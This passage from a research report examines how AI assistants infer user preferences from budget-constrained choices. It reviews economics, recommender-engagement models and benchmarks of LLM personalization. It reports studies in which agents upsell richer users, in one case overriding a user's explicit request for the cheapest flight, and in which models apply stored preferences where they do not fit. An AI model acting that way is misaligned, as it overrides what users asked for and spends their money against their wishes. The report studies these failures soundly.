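where C is the cost of a search, p is the price it finds, and δ is how fast that price creeps up with each repeat purchase. Suppose a careful comparison of flights costs the traveller $15 worth of time, the fare is $120, and sticking with the same airline adds 1% per booking. Then r = √(30/1.2) = 5, so her ten bookings contain only two decisions. Even if she could afford every flight, two decisions would give odds of about 55 to 1 that she is thrifty, under the same logit assumptions that gave 485 million to 1 for ten.

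Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. The thesis has a weak point: nobody can observe a listener's accumulated skill, so an economist can redescribe almost any change of taste as a change in skill. It is still a good working rule for avoiding misattribution, because an observer who follows it looks for a price or a budget before inferring a value. Taken literally, it is less helpful to an assistant. If two travellers with the same $400 allowance book different flights, the assistant has to serve them differently, whether the cause is a taste or something in their past.

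### Preferences made on the spot

The psychological evidence against fixed preferences began with gambling experiments. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) describe three experiments in which people chose between a bet with a better chance of winning and one with a bigger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize.

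Someone might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $50, but price the first at $8 and the second at $12. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the prize strongly influences the price. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so they were not limited to the laboratory.

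In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) asked in what sense preferences exist at all if people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. Drawing on two decades of such research, Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than simply reporting one they already had. On this view, the traveller could give conflicting answers to a site that asks her to pick a flight and a site that asks what she would pay for extra legroom, and neither answer would be the true one.

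People often construct their preferences, but few need to do so when one option is obviously much worse. The reversals also involve options that are close in value and hard to compare. Many of the choices that recommenders record are like this, but not all.

### How stable is an appetite for risk?

Attitudes to risk are a good place to look for a stable preference, because researchers have measured them repeatedly in the same people. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys, covering 579,114 respondents. Depending on the measure, respondents said how willing they were to take risks, reported how often they did risky things, or completed a task such as choosing between lotteries. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people that isn't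 random error.

| Kind of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The self-ratings were almost as stable as ratings of major personality traits, though all the correlations fell as the time between surveys increased. People's behavior in a single task predicted their behavior in the next one much less well.

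The different kinds of measure were barely correlated with each other, at about 0.1 or lower. How often people take risks therefore accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in how willing they say they are to take them. Random error explained little of this disagreement.

A purchase log most resembles the frequency measures, which are stable partly for reasons unrelated to taste. Bagaïni and colleagues note that these measures also reflect addiction and opportunity, since people who own a car have more chances to drive dangerously. Smoking had the highest reliability of any behaviour, at 0.91, yet some of the smokers presumably wanted to quit.

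### Tastes that people never get to discover

Low income can also keep people from finding out what they like. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, modelled a consumer whose true tastes never change but who learns them only by trying things. Trying something new means giving up something else, so she never tries some goods. In the model, this is more likely if she is poor or impatient, or if the good is rare, expensive or unappealing at first sight. Her choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what she would like best.

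She also ends up underrating things more often than overrating them, because she tries the things she overrates and learns better, but never tries the ones she underrates. In an online experiment, Delaney and colleagues confirmed nearly every prediction they could test, and participants made more errors than the theory implied.

Suppose the traveller now earns a good salary and pays for her own holidays. The direct flight costs $140 more than the cheap seat. She guesses that the extra comfort is worth $90 to her, but after one direct flight she would value it at $200. She therefore keeps booking the cheap seat, and by that $200 valuation she loses $60 per trip. She can afford the direct flight now, but she couldn't in her twenties, so she never learned how much she would value it.

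### The fox and the grapes

A long shortage may also change what a person wants. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called the fox's new attitude an *adaptive preference*, one that shifts to fit the available options without the person intending it. Elster used the fable against utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, a utilitarian has to say it loses nothing by going without them.

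Elster distinguished adaptive preference formation from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised, which he thought a free person could do. He also distinguished it from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country will probably still prefer it if a flat in the city comes up, whereas an adapted preference tends to reverse when more options become available.

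The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and oppression. Sen argued that people deprived for a long time often limit their desires to what seems possible and take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of their satisfaction makes their lives look better than they are. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for less pay than the men and did not protest. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that governments should ask what people are able to do and be, as well as whether they are content.

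One objection to this conclusion is that it lets an outsider overrule what people say they want. Donald Bruckner, in a 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, pointed out that many of them are reasonable. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to a constraint, and nobody would tell her she doesn't really like swimming. Bruckner's test is whether she endorses the preference when she reflects on it, whatever caused it.

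In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader agreed with Sen and Nussbaum that some adapted preferences are bad for the people who hold them, but denied that these people have lost the ability to choose for themselves. A woman who lets her husband eat first may be protecting her position in a household she can't afford to leave. Khader proposed that aid workers ask whether a preference is compatible with a person's basic flourishing and whether the person would be likely to give it up in better conditions, and then work out with that person what to change.

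Bruckner's test is hard to apply when people's circumstances have also shaped how they reflect on their preferences. Jayamma, for example, might endorse her acceptance of low pay because she has adapted to it. Khader's standard handles her case better, but it depends on an agreed account of flourishing. The stakes of choosing cheap flights are low enough that the traveller's endorsement seems sufficient.

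### A right prediction and the wrong advice

The traveller might live on a tight budget for twenty years, then get the job with the $400 allowance and keep booking the $120 seat. She may have been thrifty all along. She may be following a habit she hasn't reconsidered, or underestimate how much she would enjoy a comfortable flight because she has never had one. Or she may have come to dislike spending money on comfort, whoever pays.

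In that last case, we can't neatly attribute her choice to either her budget or her values, because she now prefers the cheap seat whatever she can afford, but wouldn't if she had earned more at twenty-five. Raising her allowance shows what she wants today, but not what she would have wanted with a different past or would want after a year of direct flights.

An assistant that predicts another cheap booking will be right in all four cases, so it doesn't need to tell them apart to predict accurately. It does need to tell them apart to give the right advice. A traveller who values thrift and endorses it should get the cheap seat without being urged to pay for legroom. One who has never tried the direct flight would benefit from a suggestion to try it once, and one acting from habit might only need a reminder that her limit has gone up.

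### Engagement can rise while welfare falls

People can also hold conflicting preferences at the same moment, as when someone scrolls through videos while wishing she would stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose designers want to make users happy but see only how long users stay. It compares the platform to a party host who keeps refilling the crisps because the guests keep eating them.

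Their user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Each item gives the considered side an average value v, and it costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that the considered side wants another. Once it is done, she leaves unless the item she has just seen hooks her impulsive side, which happens with probability p. Her expected welfare from a visit is

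(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the expected number of items she views is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers the ones she viewed after she had had enough. The second term adds to her viewing but subtracts from her welfare. If her welfare under the formula is negative, she stays away.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform make its content steadily more tempting.

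| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items viewed per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

Her engagement doubles to ten items per visit while her welfare falls to zero, and then she leaves without warning. The platform could also have reached ten items by making the content hold her considered interest for longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.9, she views ten items per visit, but her welfare is 10. Her visits are equally long in both cases, so the platform can't tell from their length which kind of change it has made.

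Kleinberg and colleagues allow that tempting content can be good for people. If more tempting items are also more valuable, engagement and welfare can rise together up to a point and then diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that what a person wants on reflection is what they really want, the same normative assumption that Evans and colleagues made about the walker and the donut shop.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

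Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether users' engagement on a real platform diverges from their considered judgement. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, share, linger and so on. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

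Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. Among political tweets, however, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. Engagement therefore matched what users said they wanted tolerably well overall, but poorly for political tweets.

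A later audit suggests that the kind of engagement matters. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X. The users' values correlated positively (0.30) with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with those the algorithm promoted. Posts that users liked or shared tended to match their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts they object to. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that angry replies therefore bring users more of what angers them. They have not tested this causally, and their data on users' engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

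Asking people what they want has drawbacks, whether or not their words guide an AI agent better than their choices do. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked users' Twitter feeds by their stated preferences, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, mostly because the re-ranking dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to re-rank, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose from.

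## Can AI assistants tell a lasting preference from a passing circumstance?

To use past conversations well, an assistant has to infer from them what a user wants and in which situations she wants it. When she asks for something new, it has to decide whether a known preference should affect the answer. Researchers have tested these two abilities separately, and models have trouble with both. The tests give much less evidence on whether a model can recognise that an apparent preference came from a shortage of money.

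### Inferring a preference and where it holds

*Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents S2Pref, a dataset built around the distinction between stable and situational preferences. Each of its roughly 10,000 entries is based on a conversation that implies one kind or the other. Its three tasks test whether a model prioritizes clues from the context, whether it takes the initiative in resolving ambiguity, and how efficiently it infers what the user wants.

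When a user asks for a cheap hotel because her rent is due, her preference doesn't fit neatly into either the lasting or the situational group. A model might call it situational, which would at least keep the model from suggesting cheap hotels indefinitely.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on preferences tied to a particular person, place, tool or activity. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr Chen, after earlier disagreements, but welcomes computational methods when writing with Dr Park.

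Each of the 756 test cases contains eight earlier conversations and a new request. The simulated user hints at a preference by criticising the assistant's replies until one satisfies that preference. In a third of the cases, the user has a conflicting preference in another context. In another third, the user previously had the opposite preference in the same context. The model has to infer which preference applies to the new request and, in a separate task, write a reply that satisfies it.

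Kim and colleagues split each preference into parts and counted how many the model had found. If the true preference has three parts and the model lists four, two of which are correct, its *precision* is 2/4, or 50%, and its *recall* is 2/3, or 67%. None of the ten models tested exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. Models that inferred preferences better also tended to write more suitable replies (a correlation of 0.76). The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which are now outdated. Larger models did better, so current ones may well score higher.

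A higher score still wouldn't show that a model can distinguish what users want from what limits their choices, because Kim and colleagues define a contextual preference broadly enough to include constraints. A model could get full marks even if it described a user's tight budget as something she wanted.

### Deciding whether a known preference applies

Someone who likes music with a strong beat may ask her assistant for something to help her fall asleep. Her preference is real, but acting on it would keep her awake. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce RPEval, a test in which a model sees a request and a stored preference and chooses whether to ignore the preference, use it to support a more general answer, or let it dominate the answer. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly.

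| | Preference to ignore | Preference that should support | Preference that should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

For preferences they should have ignored, three of the four models were right less than 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, even though the prompt included a reminder to judge whether each memory applied. When a request came with several preferences, people labelled all of them correctly 73% of the time, but no model did so more than 6% of the time.

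Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, uses the model to estimate how likely the user would be to phrase her request as she did if she wanted the preference applied. Suppose the music lover wants a strong beat 70% of the time and calm music the rest of the time. She might have a 5% chance of asking for something to sleep to if she wanted a strong beat, and a 50% chance if she wanted calm music. If she does ask for something to sleep to, the probability that she wants a strong beat is 0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 19%. Feng and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy by about 35% and resolved nearly 80% of the bad answers they had collected from a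 large commercial assistant.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested formal messages that an assistant writes to someone else on the user's behalf. Each of ten fictional users has five preferences about style, such as a humorous tone, emojis or the nickname "Rambo". The models wrote messages for 39 combinations of recipient and task, such as resolving a tax discrepancy with a tax official. Human annotators decided which preferences suited which messages, and the researchers kept only clear cases. For example, bold text is acceptable in the tax letter, but jokes aren't.

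The *misapplication rate* is the share of unsuitable preferences that a model applies anyway. The last column of the table shows this rate after Yoon and colleagues told the models to apply preferences only where appropriate.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Misapplication rate | Misapplication rate with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
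| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

One message to a tenant screening company described a rental history as "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". Mistral 7B had the lowest misapplication rate of the ten models, at 38%, but it also applied only half of the suitable preferences. All ten models could recall every stored preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the results. The instruction helped a lot, while reducing the use of suitable preferences by less than four percentage points.

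Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested newer models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the stored preference and the request stay the same but the circumstances change, so the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two. For example, a user who thinks food is worth ordering only if it is mouth-numbingly spicy asks what to order at a noodle place. In one situation she has the bowl to herself, and in the other she is sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

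In one version of the test, the model picks from the same four replies in both situations, and in the other it writes its own. The model succeeds on a pair of situations only if it uses the preference where relevant and ignores it where it isn't, while still answering the request. The table includes the best and worst models on each measure.

| Model | Pairs correct when choosing a reply | Pairs correct when writing a reply | Preference used in both written replies |
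|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

The two success rates aren't strictly comparable, because Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which a written reply offered both options without committing to one. But even when a model had chosen correctly in both situations, it usually used the preference in both of its written replies to the same pair.

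Telling models that a preference can be true without being applicable helped less here than the instruction in BenchPreS did. It raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing replies from 18% to 27% but did not change Kimi K3's. It also made most models less likely to use the preference when choosing replies in cases where it did apply. The BenchPreS instruction may have helped more because jokes in a tax letter are plainly wrong, whereas here a model has to work out why a companion's hiccups matter.

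### The decision shifts when the model has to answer

When a model applies a preference that doesn't suit the situation, it might have failed to recognise that the preference didn't fit, recognised this but decided to apply it anyway, or decided to leave it out and then used it while writing. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tested these possibilities on open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, using the cases from BenchPreS and RPEval.

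When Gemma 4 31B was asked only whether each preference applied, it correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones in BenchPreS. But when it was asked to write the message, another model scored its use of those same preferences at 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Linear probes, the kind of detector Wu and Shi used to look for motives inside Gemma, could still identify which preferences applied from the model's internal activity, so the model hadn't lost the information it needed.

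Jang and colleagues then had four models label the preferences and write the reply in a single response. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models more often followed a wrong label than departed from a right one. Over-personalisation therefore seems to arise mainly when the model labels the preferences, rather than when it writes the reply. The labels themselves change when the model also has to produce an answer.

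To isolate the cause, the researchers changed only the instructions for what the model should do after labelling the preferences, and measured how strongly it favoured "apply" before it wrote any answer. Telling it to finish with "Task completed." had little effect or shifted it away from "apply". Telling it to answer the user shifted every model towards "apply" on every dataset.

They measured this leaning as the logarithm of the odds of "apply". Suppose a suitable preference scores 2 and an unsuitable one −2, so the model applies them with probabilities of 88% and 12%. If both scores rise by 3, about the average shift for the smallest model on BenchPreS, the probabilities become 99% and 73%. The gap between the scores has not changed, so the model can still distinguish the two preferences, but it now usually applies both. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, with the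 models ranking suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before.

This helps explain why models that follow preferences more closely can also misapply them more often. Anything that makes a model readier to follow preferences will increase both correct and incorrect uses, unless the model also gets better at telling the two apart. Yoon and colleagues found that turning on step-by-step reasoning increased both in two families of models. They suggest that training rewards models for following preferences without teaching them when not to, and that reasoning models may turn each preference into a goal to carry out.

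But the two rates don't have to rise together. Six of the models in BenchPreS applied between 86% and 89% of suitable preferences, while their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%.

Jang and colleagues tried undoing the shift by subtracting its average size from the model's scores. The smallest model then rejected 71% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS, up from 15%. Estimating this correction requires labelled examples for each model and dataset, which an assistant in ordinary use wouldn't have.

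A more practical method is to ask the model in a separate request which preferences are suitable, then give it those answers when it writes. With this method, Gemma's use of unsuitable preferences on BenchPreS fell from 9.4 to 1.1, and its use of suitable ones stayed at 8.2. On RPEval, where the preferences were stated explicitly, its use of unsuitable ones fell only from 8.3 to 5.2.

When asked only to decide whether to apply each preference, these models also recognised 74% to 81% of the explicit RPEval preferences they should ignore, far more than the models Feng and colleagues tested. The labels may explain part of the difference. Jang and colleagues merged "support" and "dominate" into "apply". With the original three labels, an unsure model could pick "support" as a compromise.

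### A birthday gift for a sister

People also buy gifts for reasons unrelated to their own tastes. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write memories that state the evidence for a claim about a user, the situations where it holds, and whether it is still current. The claim can be a constraint as well as a preference, so this format can record unpaid rent, which other memory tools may lose.

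In one test, a user says she has really gotten into jasmine tea, then says she has bought some as a birthday gift for her sister. She later asks what to buy for herself. According to the answer key, the assistant should suggest something completely new. In ten such stories on different topics, an agent based on Qwen never chose this kind of answer, and one based on DeepSeek chose it once.

Suggesting the tea again is reasonable because the user had already said that she liked it, even though the suggestion looks like a failure to distinguish a gift from a sign of her taste. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key is strict. They also found that all ten memories correctly recorded the gift. A fairer test would leave out the user's initial remark that she liked the tea.

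Other tests in the same set had clearer answers. When a preference applied only with a partner present, but the user asked about doing something alone, the Qwen agent set the preference aside in all ten cases and the DeepSeek agent in only two. When the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, one agent complied in one case out of ten and the other in two, although the memory marked the preference as withdrawn every time. So an assistant may still recommend cheap hotels after payday, even if it has stored "wanted a cheap hotel because rent was due".

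### Models wrote much of the test material

Most of these tests use synthetic cases, and in some of them language models also supplied the correct answers.

| Test | Who wrote the cases | Who set the correct answers | Who scored written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | Mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same model; people checked them and edited about 9% of cases | GPT-4o |
| RPEval | GPT-4.1 | An automated process; people checked the final test set | GPT-4.1 |
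| BenchPreS | Researchers, adapting an earlier dataset | People | DeepSeek-R1 |
| PairPref | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, with checks by DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |

The human labels make BenchPreS's judgments of what counts as a mistake the most reliable of the four, and its scoring model agreed with people on 89% of 300 replies. For PairPref, two people reviewed 200 pairs and both confirmed the original answers for 180. But the researchers had revised 107 of those pairs beforehand, so the review doesn't show how many of the pairs they used to test the models were sound. Nobody checked the automatic scores for PairPref's written replies, so the very low success rates on those are less certain than its results for choosing replies.

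### How far the tests bear on money

CUPID mostly varies the people, places and activities involved, and BenchPreS varies a message's recipient and purpose. PairPref does vary money and time. The user's resources differ in 110 of its pairs, and the time she has differs in 136. These pairs make up a fifth of the test, but PairPref gives no separate scores for them.

One of these pairs concerns a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. Her prepaid wristband has plenty of credit in the first situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When choosing from the four replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the cheaper house coffee in the second. When writing its own reply to the second, it told her to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to another coffee shop. That could be good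 advice, but only if she has money beyond what is on the wristband.

The model has to detect that a limit now prevents the coffee drinker from acting on a real preference. The traveller may have no preference for cheap flights, in which case the assistant has to detect that a past limit made it look as if she did. RPEval, BenchPreS and PairPref all supply the model with preferences that the user really has, so a model could get full marks on all three and still infer from ten cheap bookings that the traveller is thrifty.

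PairPref is more relevant to what happens after an assistant makes that mistake. Suppose it has stored "prefers cheap flights", and the traveller then mentions that her employer will pay up to $400. The models tested used the stored preference in both written replies in 71% to 92% of pairs, so an assistant built on one of them could easily keep recommending the $120 seat.

A direct test would give a model three histories of the same ten bookings and ask what the traveller would book with $400. The first history would mention the $150 limit, the second would mention that she had plenty of money, and the third wouldn't mention money at all. For the third, the correct answer would be that the bookings don't show what she wants.

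## How does a wrong profile distort advice about money, health and education?

An assistant that has misjudged what a user wants may recommend the wrong flight or leave out a warning she needs. She often can't tell, because every sentence in the answer may be true. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with invented users, in which researchers change only the information a model has about the user and compare its advice. In one case involving real patients, an algorithm used past spending on health care as a measure of illness.

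### Dearer recommendations for richer users

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents recommend different things to rich and poor users who make the same request. They invented 32 users, all named Alex, by combining two levels of each of five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every combination appears once, so the 16 users with high net worth have the same mix of jobs, illnesses and neighbourhoods as the 16 who are short of money, and some of the rich users are hourly workers in poor areas.

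The agents searched fixed catalogues of 200 options each and recommended five. Flights from Denver to Chicago cost between $91 and $883, and health insurance plans between $85 and $1,350 a month. Doctoral programmes in computer science cost students up to $61,000 a year net, though some paid students as much as $20,000. The study tested thirteen models in about 325,000 trials. In the main condition, the agent could look up the user's attributes but had no instruction to take them into account.

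Because the prices were fixed, an agent could affect what a user would pay only through the options it picked. Priyanshu and colleagues measured this effect as a gap:

Δ = E[p(r) | rich] − E[p(r) | poor]

Here p(r) is the average price of the five recommendations, and E is the average over the users in each group. If rich users' lists average $350 and poor users' lists average $250, the gap is $100. Some users stated no price preference, some asked for the cheapest option, some asked for the best, and some set a price limit. The table shows the gap across all four kinds of request for eight of the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no figure for doctoral programmes because it too often made up catalogue entries.

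| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to rich users in every catalogue where their results were usable. Qwen3.5-2B and GPT-5-nano had the smallest price gaps between rich and other users on flights, but for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% but hardly used them when choosing flights, so an agent can find out that a user is rich without steering her towards a more expensive seat.

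Priyanshu and colleagues also ran the agents with no information about the user. Compared with those runs, personal information raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for rich users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones. For insurance, it raised the average monthly price by $172 for rich users and lowered it by $14 for poor ones, a drop small enough that it could be chance. The researchers conclude that the agents mostly upsell people who seem to have money. But agents that know nothing about a user may already recommend fairly cheap options, which would leave less room for prices to fall than to rise.

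For doctoral programmes, by contrast, poor applicants' recommendations moved further from the baseline than rich applicants' did, though only by about 3 percentile points in the catalogue's price ranking. Agents tended to recommend higher-ranked departments to rich applicants and fully funded places to poor ones. A funded place may be good advice for someone without savings, but a poor applicant who would gladly borrow to attend a stronger department may never learn that the agent passed it over. A rich applicant may pay for a place when another department would have funded her.

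### Being able to pay is not the same as wanting to

A recommender that ignores the traveller's $150 limit infers that she isn't interested in comfort, when she just can't afford it. These agents seem to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a user who can pay more is willing to, though a thrifty traveller with a million dollars still wants the $120 seat.

Wealth is some evidence of willingness to pay, since an extra $140 matters less to someone with plenty of money. If a rich user asks only for a flight to Chicago, it is reasonable for an agent to suggest a few comfortable flights. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that she may prefer them, and they did not measure whether the more expensive recommendations left anyone better or worse off. They make an exception for users who had said what they wanted.

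When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The cheapest flight cost $91, so rich users' lists averaged $245 above it, although the paper at one point gives that excess as $208. Any list of five flights will average somewhat more than the cheapest one, but poor users' lists averaged only $37 more. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. A user who sees a list can still look for something cheaper, which she couldn't do if the agent had bought the ticket without asking.

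A guess based on wealth should carry little weight once a traveller asks for "the cheapest flight". Suppose 70% of rich travellers would rather pay for comfort and the other 30% are thrifty, and that 2% of the first group and 60% of the second would make that request. The probability that a rich traveller who makes it wants to pay for comfort is then 0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 7%.

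GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came much closer to doing what the user asked, with gaps of $21 and $20. Opus had the largest flight gap overall, so most of that overall gap presumably came from requests that left the agent room to guess. So the evidence that agents override an instruction is strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash but much weaker for these two.

When users asked for a flight under $200 instead of the "cheapest" flight, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly arithmetic, because the gap can't exceed $109 if every recommended flight costs between $91 and $200. Priyanshu and colleagues also suspect that a model with a profile interprets "cheapest" relative to what the user can comfortably afford, which it can't do with a fixed dollar limit.

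### Past choices change what a model will spend

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much language models will pay on a user's behalf. The researchers gave three language models 240 pairs of hotel rooms in Hong Kong, told them to choose for the user, and fitted a logit model to the choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price gives the amount the language model will spend on that feature. For instance, if a harbour view adds 0.5 to a room's utility and each extra HK$100 subtracts 0.2, the view is worth HK$250.

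The table shows what the models would pay per night for access to the hotel's club, which serves breakfast and evening cocktails. In an earlier study, human guests valued it at HK$437.

| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |
| Chose the dearer room three times | about HK$12,000 | about HK$11,500 | about HK$8,500 |
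| On business, employer pays | HK$9,746 | HK$12,730 | HK$92,562 |
| Student on a budget | −HK$190 | HK$160 | Always took the cheapest room |

The rooms differed in price by at most HK$1,600, so any figure above that means only that the model would have paid the extra cost of the club in any of these pairs. HK$92,562 is therefore not a reliable estimate, but it does show that price had almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices.

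The prompts about the business traveller and the student state a goal as well as a budget. The employer wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible, and the student wants to travel as cheaply as possible. A model that ignores price for the business traveller and considers only price for the student is following its instructions, though rather rigidly. Reusens and colleagues point out that even a student might pay a little more for a booking she can cancel.

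The models spent far more freely after seeing the three past choices, even though the prompt gave no goal for those choices and didn't mention who paid. Suppose the traveller's assistant has seen her book three comfortable rooms on her employer's account. If it behaves like these models, it will probably spend her own money as freely as her employer's when she plans a holiday.

Past choices of the cheaper room had a less consistent effect. Three such choices lowered most of the values but raised the value of the view in all three models. A single clear example of a cheap choice raised the amount GPT-4o would pay for every feature except the minibar. The amount an assistant will pay on a user's behalf also depends partly on how the hotel describes itself. When Reusens and colleagues cut the description of the club to a bare mention, the club's estimated value roughly halved.

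Unlike these experiments, one described by ProMarket, an economics publication, had people spend their own money. Its 265 participants had €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. Those who took advice from a chatbot tended to spend more than those who used an ordinary search, without getting better products. The chatbots had no profile of the buyers, and one of the three had instructions to push expensive products, so the experiment doesn't show what a profile would add. It does suggest that people act on a chatbot's advice when doing so costs them money.

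### Hiding a user's finances

If an agent misuses what it knows about a user's money, the obvious remedy is to hide that information from the agent. Priyanshu and colleagues tried hiding one attribute at a time. The table shows the monthly insurance gap for four of the models.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Employment hidden | Finances hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $284 | $317 | −$9 |
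| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $217 | $246 | −$3 |
| GPT-5-mini | $124 | $105 | $1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $122 | $171 | −$14 |

Hiding finances nearly removed the gap, while hiding employment increased it for most models, by 40% for GPT-5.5. (One passage of the paper gives GPT-5.5's gap with employment hidden as $151, but the results table gives $171, which matches the 40% increase.) Hiding employment probably increased the gap because half the rich users have low-paid jobs. Without that conflicting evidence, the agent relies more on their bank balances.

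Hiding users' finances probably works less well than the near-zero gaps suggest. Among the 32 invented users, every combination of job, neighbourhood and finances is equally common, so an agent can't infer a user's finances from her job and neighbourhood. Among real people, both are closely related to finances, so an agent that couldn't see a user's savings might still guess that she was rich.

An agent that can read a user's email may not need a profile to treat users differently. Priyanshu and colleagues gave each user an inbox of ten messages, two for each attribute. A message with the subject "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentions capital gains of $847,000 if the user is rich and wages of $31,400 if she is poor. Agents that saw only the subject lines, which were the same for both groups, showed no significant gap. When agents could read all ten messages, the average flight gap was about a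 third as large as it was with the profile.

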